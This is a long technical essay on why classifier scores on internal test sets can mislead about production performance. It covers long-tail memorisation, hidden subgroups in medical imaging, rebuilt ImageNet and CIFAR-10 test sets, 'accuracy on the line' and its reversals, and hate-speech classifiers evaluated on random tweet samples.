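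In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and measured how much more often networks labelled an image correctly when they had trained on it than when they had not. For about 32% of the training images, the difference was at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

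They also looked for test images that depended on particular memorised training images. They found 1,462 in ImageNet, or 2.9% of its test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. In CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 classes, they removed the influential training images and retrained the network. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

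Some of this benefit would disappear in production. The strongest links nearly always joined near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which were in both halves of the data because of how people collected them. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those joined similar-looking images from different sources, as the theory predicts.

It is still uncertain how far the theory extends. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes later mathematical support for Feldman's conclusion but cautions that it may not carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a classifier may handle some kinds of cases it has never seen, which Feldman's simple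 model rules out.

If accuracy on a rare kind of input depends on one or two memorised examples, anything that limits memorisation will hurt rare kinds most. Feldman and Zhang give the example of compressing a model to save computing power. If an organisation tests a full-sized classifier and then releases a compressed version, accuracy on rare inputs could fall with little change in the overall score.

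### Weak subgroups behind a good average

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens when a class contains unlabelled subgroups. The researchers examined a classifier that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays and had an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers labelled the drains, they found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with one and 0.77 for patients without.

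About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so treated patients dominated the average. These patients needed the classifier least, because doctors had already found and treated their collapsed lungs. The overall score was accurate for that test set but a poor guide to whether the classifier would find new cases, which can be fatal if untreated.

The same researchers studied a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. Its recall was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, which were 6% of the total. The 90.0% recall is based on only 38 cases, though the difference was statistically significant.

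A classifier can perform better on a rare subgroup than on a common one. In a set of X-rays of arms and hands, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the classifier detected them with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for abnormalities in general. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal images. That disease is often hard to see, and the original labels had marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal.

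*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) reports a similar distinction for a model that navigates city streets. About 14% of rare episodes were among the hardest for the model, compared with 5% of all episodes, but 76% of the hardest episodes were not rare. A team that collects more rare examples will therefore miss many of its classifier's weaknesses unless it also checks which examples the classifier gets wrong.

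Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find subgroups on which a classifier performs poorly. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they may overlook an important one. They can also inspect the classifier's mistakes for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains, though a very rare pattern is easy to miss. Or an algorithm can group similar cases and look for groups with high error rates. On the pneumothorax cases, this produced a high-error group in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. The same method did not usefully divide the X-rays of arms and hands. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories already on file, so breaking scores down by those categories may not be enough either.

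Averages cause similar problems in tests of language models. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups of similar questions and measured how evenly 36 models performed across the groups. They then removed surplus questions from over-represented groups. Scores barely changed on benchmarks where performance had been even. They shifted substantially on uneven ones such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research, because the overall score there depended heavily on how many questions of each kind the test included.

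### Tests with equal class shares

Research on long-tailed classification addresses rare classes directly, but its headline scores do not measure production performance either. Researchers usually train a classifier on data with very unequal class sizes, then test it on an equal number of examples from each class. This stops the common classes from dominating the score, which is useful for comparing training methods. But a class that makes up a thousandth of production data then counts as much toward the score as one that makes up half.

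Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test set in *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification*. They trained networks on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They then built a series of test sets that were equally skewed, but with different classes common in each. An ordinary network scored 37% on a balanced test set and between 14% and 61% on the skewed ones.

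The mix also affected which method scored highest. Of the 14 methods that Fang and colleagues compared, RIDE had the highest score on its most favourable mix, at 67%, but scored only 17% on its least favourable. Prior-LT's scores ranged only from 35% to 55%. On the balanced test, Prior-LT scored 46% and RIDE 43%, so an organisation that relied on that test would choose the worse of the two methods if its production data resembled RIDE's best case.

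Accuracy can hide such changes when it starts high. *Simultaneous Long-tailed Recognition and Multi-modal Fusion for Highly Imbalanced Multi-modal Data* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model trained on data with a 100-to-1 imbalance fell from 99.2% on a test set skewed like its training data to 95.0% on one skewed the opposite way, while its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.32. When the researchers trained the same model on balanced data, its F1 stayed between 0.82 and 0.91 on every test mix.

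An organisation can estimate production accuracy from a balanced dataset by weighting the classifier's accuracy on each class by that class's share of production data. This works only if the inputs within each class are distributed the same way in the dataset and in production. Li and Zhang (2025) make this assumption in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* and note that it is common in the field. The long tail within each class makes it doubtful in practice.

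A classifier can score well on rare classes in an internal test and still do poorly on them in new data. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 48 kinds of North American animal in wildlife-camera photographs. It scored 99.4% overall on a random test split and 99.2% on the less common, or tail, classes. On photographs of nine tail species from a different collection, it scored 52.6%. It misclassified every picture of a horse or a wild turkey, and those pictures made up 14% of the images but 30% of the errors.

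The change in class shares cannot explain this drop, because the classifier had scored 99.2% on tail classes internally. The random split had put nearly identical frames from the same camera burst in both the training and test sets. The new photographs also included more night scenes and partly hidden animals. On a third collection, the classifier did poorly even on two classes that had been common in training, recognising 65% of red deer and almost no wild boar.

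### Rare cases and large pretrained models

Pretraining on web data exposes large models to far more kinds of input than one organisation's examples would, but many concepts are rare on the web too. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that, for the models of the time, each equal gain in performance on a concept required multiplying the number of pretraining examples of that concept by the same factor. For instance, if going from 100 examples to 1,000 added five points of accuracy, gaining another five would take about 10,000 examples in total. The models also did poorly on a test set of rare concepts.

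Newer models show signs of the same pattern. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, two models from 2025, on the same number of examples of each emotion. Both tended to do worse on emotions whose names appear less often in books, such as contempt and helplessness. This is weak evidence that rarity was the cause, because contempt may be harder to recognise than happiness for other reasons.

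A 2026 competition tested classifiers on 30 known chest X-ray findings and on six rarer ones for which they had received no training labels. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, report that models pretrained on images and text improved results on both tasks, but that detecting rare findings across different hospitals remained difficult. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) concludes that the models recognised a wide range of findings but were still unreliable on rare conditions. The test at a second institution used only 79 X-rays, each chosen because it showed at least one of the six rare findings, so scores on it do not measure performance in an ordinary clinic.

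### When errors in the tail cost more

Accuracy counts every error equally, but an organisation may care far more about some errors than others. If q is a kind's share of production data, b the classifier's accuracy on it and c the loss from an error on it, the expected loss per input is Σq(1 − b)c. In the earlier example, unseen kinds made up 4% of the traffic and 38% of the errors. If each of those errors causes ten times the loss of any other error, they account for 86% of the total loss.

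In medicine, serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so errors on rare cases often do more harm. This isn't always true, however. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the poor results on degenerative joint disease were unlikely to matter clinically, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected, whereas the missed pneumothorax cases could have killed patients.

Pal and colleagues suggest weighting thinly covered kinds of example by the harm an error would do. In their illustration, based on data from a wearable sensor, a fall has a weight of 1.0 and climbing stairs 0.6. Falls make up 47% of the thinly covered recordings they list, but 59% of the weighted total. The weights are invented, but a team can use the calculation to decide which examples to collect first.

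Error penalties can also shape the classifier itself. Li and Zhang train with a table that assigns a value to each combination of true and predicted class, so that calling a sick patient healthy incurs a larger penalty than the reverse. The classifier then assigns more doubtful cases to the rare class, which catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms.

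## Does the classifier with the better internal score also do better on new data?

Researchers have tested thousands of image recognition models to see whether their ranking stays the same on new data. The ranking is usually much more stable than the scores, but there are exceptions, and these are hard to predict from an internal test set.

### Rebuilding two famous test sets

By the late 2010s, researchers had been scoring models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues rebuilt both test sets.

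The CIFAR-10 images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails whose creators had typed about 75,000 nouns into search engines. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues traced the images back to their nouns, the most common of which in the "airplane" class was "stealth bomber". They then collected unused images from Tiny Images for the same nouns in the same proportions. One researcher picked candidates, as student annotators had done for the original, and a second reviewed them. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

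For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They showed these to paid online workers in grids of 48, and the workers selected every picture that showed a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, a rough measure of how easily people recognise it. The researchers also measured selection frequency for a sample of the original images, then chose ten new images per class to match.

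Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order barely changed, as these ImageNet models show:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
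| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the relationship between accuracy on the old and new test sets well. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy is about 1.69 times old accuracy minus 72.7 points. On ImageNet, it is 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points. Both slopes are greater than 1, so a one-point lead on the old test set became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 points for ImageNet.

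The order was stable partly because the models were so different. Their accuracies on the old ImageNet test set ranged from 21% to 83%, whereas a team comparing two versions of its own classifier may see a difference of a few tenths of a point. The evidence that the order holds is weaker for differences that small. In the 2018 study of 30 CIFAR-10 models, the five best on the old test set were also the five best on the new one. The best model stayed first, but those that had ranked second to fifth now ranked fourth, fifth, third and second. Their old scores were all within 0.2 points of the best model's, and a test set of 2,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, so both orders are weak evidence of which model is better.

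A change that barely raises the internal score can also raise accuracy more on new data. Cutout is a technique that blanks out patches of the training images. Adding it to one network raised accuracy by 0.12 points on the old CIFAR-10 test set, but by about 1.5 points on the new one.

### Did reusing the test sets spoil them?

If years of tuning had fitted models to the particular images in the old test sets, the newest models should have been affected most. Each gain on the old images would have brought a smaller gain on the new ones, so the slope of the line would have been below 1. It was above 1 on both datasets, so Recht and colleagues did not blame test-set reuse for the drop in accuracy. They acknowledge that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would not change the slope.

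Another experiment in the 2018 study makes even that less likely, at least for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues reshuffled the original training and test images, retrained three networks, and tested each on five different portions of the data. One network scored 95.9% on the official test set and between 96.0% and 96.5% on the others. If its designers had tuned it to the official test images, it should have done worse on images outside that set.

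Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse did so little harm, without choosing between them. Researchers may learn too little from each score to exploit the test set, much as in competitions that deliberately limit what entrants can find out. Or networks trained in the standard way may be too similar for one to suit the test images by luck. A company that compares dozens of nearly equal candidates on 500 examples can't rely on either reason. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the differences between models were often several points.

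### Why the ImageNet scores fell

Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. One used only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the old test set. The other used the ten most often selected images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. On the matched test set, it was 11.8 points lower. The researchers had checked the labels in all three new sets by hand, so average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled images they included. Classifiers' accuracy on each new set was still linearly related to their accuracy on the old one.

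The 11.8-point drop remained puzzling, because the matched images should have been as easy to recognise as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of it to the matching. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequencies are noisy. The Flickr pool also contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. If eight out of ten workers select a Flickr picture, that score is therefore more likely to overstate how often workers in general would select it than the same score for an ImageNet picture.

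Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another only fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but will land heads only about half the time in later flips.

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2%, and the new images, which were meant to match them, averaged 80.7%. In the first measurements, the new images had averaged slightly higher. Adjusting for the difference reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. They also repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgements per image. As their explanation predicts, this noisier matching produced a harder test set, and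 the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

This result supports the view that the new images were harder, and explains why. It does not explain the CIFAR-10 drop, since that test set did not use selection frequencies. If an organisation refreshes its test set by matching new examples to old ones on a noisy rating of difficulty, the new examples will tend to be harder than their ratings indicate, and the team may wrongly conclude that its classifier has deteriorated.

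### How the order can survive a fall in accuracy

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which accuracy falls but the order stays the same. Suppose the data contain easy and hard items, and every classifier's error rate is κ times as high on hard items as on easy ones. A classifier has an error rate of e on easy items. The share of hard items is h in the internal test set and h′ in the new data. Then

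internal error = (1 − h)e + hκe = e(1 + h(κ − 1))

new error = (1 − h′)e + h′κe = e(1 + h′(κ − 1)).

Dividing the second by the first cancels e:

new error / internal error = (1 + h′(κ − 1)) / (1 + h(κ − 1)).

The ratio depends on the data and on κ, but not on how good the classifier is. If κ is 5 and the share of hard items rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio is 2.2/1.4, or about 1.57, for every classifier:

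| | Better classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error on easy items | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Error on hard items | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Internal error (10% hard) | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| New error (30% hard) | 6.3% | 12.6% |

The better classifier stays ahead, and its lead grows from 4 points to 6.3. The slope of the line can also be greater than 1 because, if new error is 1.57 times internal error, each point of accuracy gained internally adds 1.57 points on the new data.

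Some evidence suggests that the mix of easy and hard items does change in this way. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored each image by how hard it is for a model to classify. Datasets from other sources contained more of the hard images, and this was a major cause of the lower accuracy on those datasets.

But Recht and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration. The error ratios they measured varied from about 1.7 for some of the simpler CIFAR-10 networks to about 3 for some of the more accurate ones. One possible reason is that better networks had eliminated more of their errors on easy images than on hard ones, which would give them a higher κ.

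If κ differs enough between classifiers, their ranking can reverse when the share of hard items changes. Suppose classifier A gets 2% of easy items and 22% of hard items wrong, while classifier B gets 4% and 9% wrong. With 10% hard items, A has the lower error rate, at 4.0% against 4.5%. With 30% hard items, B has the lower rate, at 5.5% against 8.0%. A classifier that scores better internally because of small gains on common inputs can therefore do worse on long-tailed production data if it handles rare inputs badly.

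### Accuracy on the line

The order might have stayed stable only because the rebuilt test sets were close copies of the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the relationship much more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. For each, they compared accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution accuracy) with accuracy on data from a different source (out-of-distribution accuracy).

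They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

Recht and colleagues had already shown why a straight line might appear on such a scale. Suppose each model has a single level of skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If difficulties also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

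Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit scale undoes Φ, so the plotted value rises linearly with skill on any such test set. Two test sets may have different values of μ and σ, but each model has the same s on both, so plotting the models' values on one set against their values on the other also gives a straight line. This relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's skill on everything.

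Miller and colleagues measured how closely models followed a line using R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. Some of their results were:

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
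| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife-camera photographs | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife-camera photographs | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

For satellite images, accuracy on new data meant accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, so the result covers more than average accuracy. On several datasets, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

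Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours. Models with an internal accuracy of about 95% scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Another exception was CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, where R² was only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. No one has a general rule for predicting which shifts will produce a line.

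Pretrained models can show a different relationship between internal accuracy and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images without any CIFAR-10 training. These models lost less accuracy on new images than CIFAR-10-trained models with the same internal score. The same could happen when an organisation compares a classifier trained on its own data with a general-purpose model. The in-house classifier has learned the peculiarities of the internal data, which may give it an advantage that disappears in production.

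### When a higher score goes with worse results

If some classifiers rely on a shortcut more than others, the one with the highest internal score could perform worst in production. Few early studies found this pattern. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers had missed it because of how they chose their models.

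One study retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on the Camelyon17 tissue images, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised internal accuracy but lowered accuracy on images from a new hospital. The researchers then trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each one to use different features. This gave a wider range of scores and a clearer pattern, in which accuracy at the new hospital first rose with internal accuracy and then fell as internal accuracy kept rising.

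When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the standard versions trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared, and the models had similar internal scores but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Earlier studies had mostly compared finished models with different designs, which may make similar mistakes. An engineer who saves a classifier at several points during training and releases the version with the best internal score is making the kind of comparison in which Teney and colleagues found the reversal.

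Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one, models sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, and the new abstracts came from a different period. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about production because its designers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test images. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are. Their experiments show that an organisation can't assume a positive correlation, but not that it should expect a negative one.

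Labelling errors can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something other than the real signal, and whatever it uses may mislead it when the data change. Collecting more data did not solve the problem and could make it worse. Memorisation, which helps a classifier with rare inputs, can therefore hurt its performance on new data when some of the memorised labels are wrong.

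Another objection, made by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that many benchmarks meant to expose shortcuts fail to do so, because the shortcuts still work well enough in their test data. A model that depends on them can then do well on both the old and new data. On this view, a strong positive correlation between the two scores suggests that the benchmark cannot show whether a model relies on shortcuts.

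This is a good reason not to treat the line as proof that models have learned the right features. It matters less to someone who only wants to choose a classifier, because a classifier that uses a shortcut will still do well in production if the shortcut works there. The disagreement is then about whether production data resemble the benchmarks where shortcuts still work or the ones where they fail, and the internal test set cannot show which.

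### Searching for subsets where the order reverses

Even if the classifier with the better internal score does better on new data overall, it may do worse on some kinds of input. A method called OODSelect produced the chest X-ray result described earlier, in which a higher internal score went with worse accuracy on about three quarters of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues start with a table that records whether each model classified each out-of-distribution example correctly. They choose how many examples to select and give every example a weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser then searches for the weights that give the most negative correlation between the models' internal accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to the chosen number. The method uses no information about what the examples show.

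The largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below made up about half of the examples in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and 25% of the photographs in a wildlife-camera dataset. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches, it made up only 6%.

Selecting examples to produce a negative correlation will tend to produce one, because with enough examples there will always be some that weaker models happen to get right and stronger ones get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the final correlation on a separate 20% of the models. For the chest X-rays, they also selected examples using some families of network and measured the correlation on others. The negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear.

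These checks make it unlikely that chance across models explains the X-ray result. They do not test whether the pattern extends to new examples, because the same X-rays were used for both selection and testing. To use the result, an organisation would need to recognise such cases when they arrive, but the researchers found only partial descriptions of them. For example, one group of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of a selected subset and 61% of the full set. The researchers also asked AI models what distinguished the selected photographs in other datasets, and the answers were inconsistent.

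A small share of the images in a subset can also cause a negative correlation across the whole subset. Suppose every model classifies 60 of 100 X-rays correctly. Models with higher internal scores do better on 25 of the others and worse on the remaining 15. Removing the 25 leaves 75 X-rays with a negative correlation, but only 15 of them cause it, because every model gets the other 60 right. So a reversal across three quarters of the images does not mean that models with higher internal scores do worse on most kinds of image, and the correlation alone does not measure how much accuracy they lose.

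Wrong labels could account for part of the effect. If a label is wrong in a two-class task, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so better models appear to do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the examples that models misclassified most often. Correlations on those examples were mostly near zero, and they concluded that label noise was not the explanation. But an example that nearly every model gets wrong can't distinguish good models from bad ones, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from mislabelled examples on which models disagree. On the chest X-rays, the 7,500 most misclassified images did have a correlation of −0.44, although OODSelect's subset of that size reached −0.98.

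The rank correlation is the most relevant figure for choosing between classifiers. It depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme ones have little effect on it. The reversal is still strong in the rank correlations for 50,000 of the 71,433 chest X-rays (−0.87) and 25,000 of the 52,823 comments (−0.73). But on 60,000 tissue images from one Camelyon17 hospital, the rank correlation was +0.28, while the ordinary correlation was −0.62. The two measures differ in the same way on the largest PACS subset.

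Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, showed no reversal when tested without further training, with correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected examples. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen the public datasets during training or may find both halves of the data equally unfamiliar. Still, the result suggests that these examples cause a reversal only in models trained on a particular dataset, and are not hard for every capable model.

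The preprint's abstract described the positive correlation as "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of example. The conference abstract uses "can be an artifact", which fits the evidence better because the subsets where the correlation reversed were large in some datasets and small in others.

### Do gains on ImageNet carry over to practical tasks?

Many teams start with a model already trained on ImageNet and retrain it on their own images. Kornblith and colleagues, cited by Recht and colleagues, found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually make better starting points, and that accuracy on the new task rises roughly linearly with ImageNet accuracy.

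In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in wildlife-camera photographs or classifying satellite images. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. For some tasks, altering the training images to add variety improved results even when switching to a model with higher ImageNet accuracy did not.

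This differs from the earlier comparisons because each model was retrained for a new task rather than tested on new data for the same one. The result is a reason for caution when choosing models from public leaderboards. A team's own labelled data at least concern the right task, even if they do not match production perfectly.

### Using the line to choose a classifier

Miller and colleagues point out that if the line holds for the shifts an organisation expects, the model with the best internal score is also the best choice for the new data. They add that after finding a line for one shift, it is reasonable to expect one for similar shifts. A company whose past classifiers kept the same ranking from one year's images to the next therefore has some basis for choosing the next classifier by its internal score. That basis is weaker if the candidates are nearly tied, if they learned from different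 kinds of data, or if one may depend more heavily on a shortcut.

The internal score does not show how accurate the chosen classifier will be on new data. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test set and 67.0% on the new matched one. If its accuracy changed by the models' average amount on the other two new test sets, it would have scored about 75% on one and 80% on the other. All three new sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website. On each set, the models' new scores plotted against their old ones followed a straight line, but the line was different for each set.

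To find the line for its own production data, an organisation needs the production accuracies of several classifiers, which normally means labelling some production inputs. Some methods try to infer the line from how often classifiers agree on unlabelled inputs, but they rely on further assumptions. The organisation can then use the line to estimate a new classifier's production accuracy from its internal score, if the classifier is similar to those already tested and the production data has not changed since.

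## What happened when moderation and deepfake classifiers met real online content?

The image-recognition studies mostly compared one curated collection of photographs with another. Research on hate speech comes closer to production conditions because a few teams have labelled random samples of everything posted on a platform, the vast majority of which is harmless. Classifiers score far lower on these samples than on ordinary test sets, but much of the drop follows arithmetically from how rare hate speech is. Deepfake detectors also score lower on real online content, and the same arithmetic cannot explain their drop.

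### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked or threatened people for a characteristic such as religion or gender, and as offensive if it was merely insulting or profane. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

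The researchers then tested open-source hate-speech classifiers, two small general-purpose language models, and Perspective, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity. Their average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on a pool of academic hate-speech datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of functional tests for known difficulties. No threshold gave the best classifier both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

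Perspective did best on the random tweets in every language except German, where an open-source classifier was ahead by half a point. Its average precision, averaged over the twelve samples, was about 45% on the academic data and 18% on HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's lead to its developers' focus on real-world use, and note that earlier evaluations on academic datasets had ranked it below academic classifiers.

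The Spanish results show that academic scores can badly mislead someone choosing between classifiers. One open-source classifier scored 73% on the academic data and 8% on HateDay, while Perspective scored 51% and 34%. The academic data combined all the existing datasets for each language, so it may well have included posts that the open-source classifiers were trained on.

### Offensive posts and overlooked targets

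Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate speech, often to object to it.

The classifiers also missed kinds of hate that academic datasets under-represent. Political hate made up 66% of all hate in the German sample, and in two-thirds of the samples it was much more common than in the academic data. Average precision was higher where the academic datasets better matched the real mix of targets (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant correlation with the number of labelled examples. This is suggestive, but there were only twelve samples. India had a good match and the highest average precision, at 43%, but it also had the highest base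 rate, which raises average precision by itself.

Zhang and Luo had noticed the overlap in vocabulary years earlier, in *Hate Speech Detection* (2018). They described hate speech as a long-tail problem, though their tail consisted of posts that lack distinctive words, not rare kinds of post. For each tweet, they calculated the share of its words that appeared in no other class. In one dataset, this share was 0.2 or less for 76% of sexist tweets and 81% of racist ones. It was 0.4 or more for only 2% of sexist tweets and 3% of racist ones, compared with 17% of harmless tweets.

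A class with many more tweets tends to have more words of its own, so this measure partly reflects class size. But Zhang and Luo found the same pattern in larger datasets with higher shares of racist and sexist tweets.

### A team's own test set and its own platform

In *NAIJAHATE*, the closest published comparison to a company's situation, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets from users with a profile location in Nigeria. They labelled a dataset of about 4,000 tweets, some chosen by keyword and others with the help of a classifier, and held back a tenth for testing. They also labelled about 30,000 random tweets from the same users under the same rules, of which only 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

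The best classifiers had an average precision of about 83% on the held-out tweets and 34% on the random ones. Thirteen networks trained on this dataset ranked almost the same on both sets, except that two neighbours swapped places and a tie on the held-out tweets disappeared on the random ones. The team's own test set therefore predicted which classifier would do best on random tweets, although it greatly overstated the average precision.

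The hateful tweets in the random sample were also much more varied. About 94% of them had none of the keywords the team had used to find training examples, compared with 7.5% in the part of the labelled data chosen by keyword.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

A lower base rate reduces average precision even if a classifier ranks posts equally well. To measure how much of a drop comes from the base rate, an analyst can hold recall and the false positive rate fixed at each threshold and recalculate precision for a different base rate.

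Tonneau and colleagues published enough to try this roughly for NaijaHate. Reviewing the highest-scored 1% of random tweets would catch 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing 10% would catch 76%. At the 1% threshold, the hateful tweets caught are 0.6 × 0.16%, or 0.096% of all tweets, so the other 0.904% are false alarms. Hateful tweets made up roughly 30% of the held-out set, which gives these figures:

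| | Top 1% flagged | Top 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Precision with 0.16% hateful | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Precision with 30% hateful | 97% | 77% |

A threshold that produces nine false alarms for every hateful tweet on the live platform would look almost perfect on the test set. If the rest of the curve of recall against false positive rate is filled in with straight lines, average precision at a 30% base rate is about 83%, the same as the score on the held-out tweets. On this estimate, the change in base rate explains essentially all of the drop from 83% to 34%.

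The estimate is rough. The two published points alone are consistent with anything from about 71% to 95%, and the 60% recall has a margin of error of about 14 points because it is based on only 49 hateful tweets. Two real differences between the datasets may also have cancelled out. The harmless tweets in the held-out set were unusually hard, because they were selected with keywords or a classifier for their resemblance to hate, while the hateful tweets in the random sample were less familiar.

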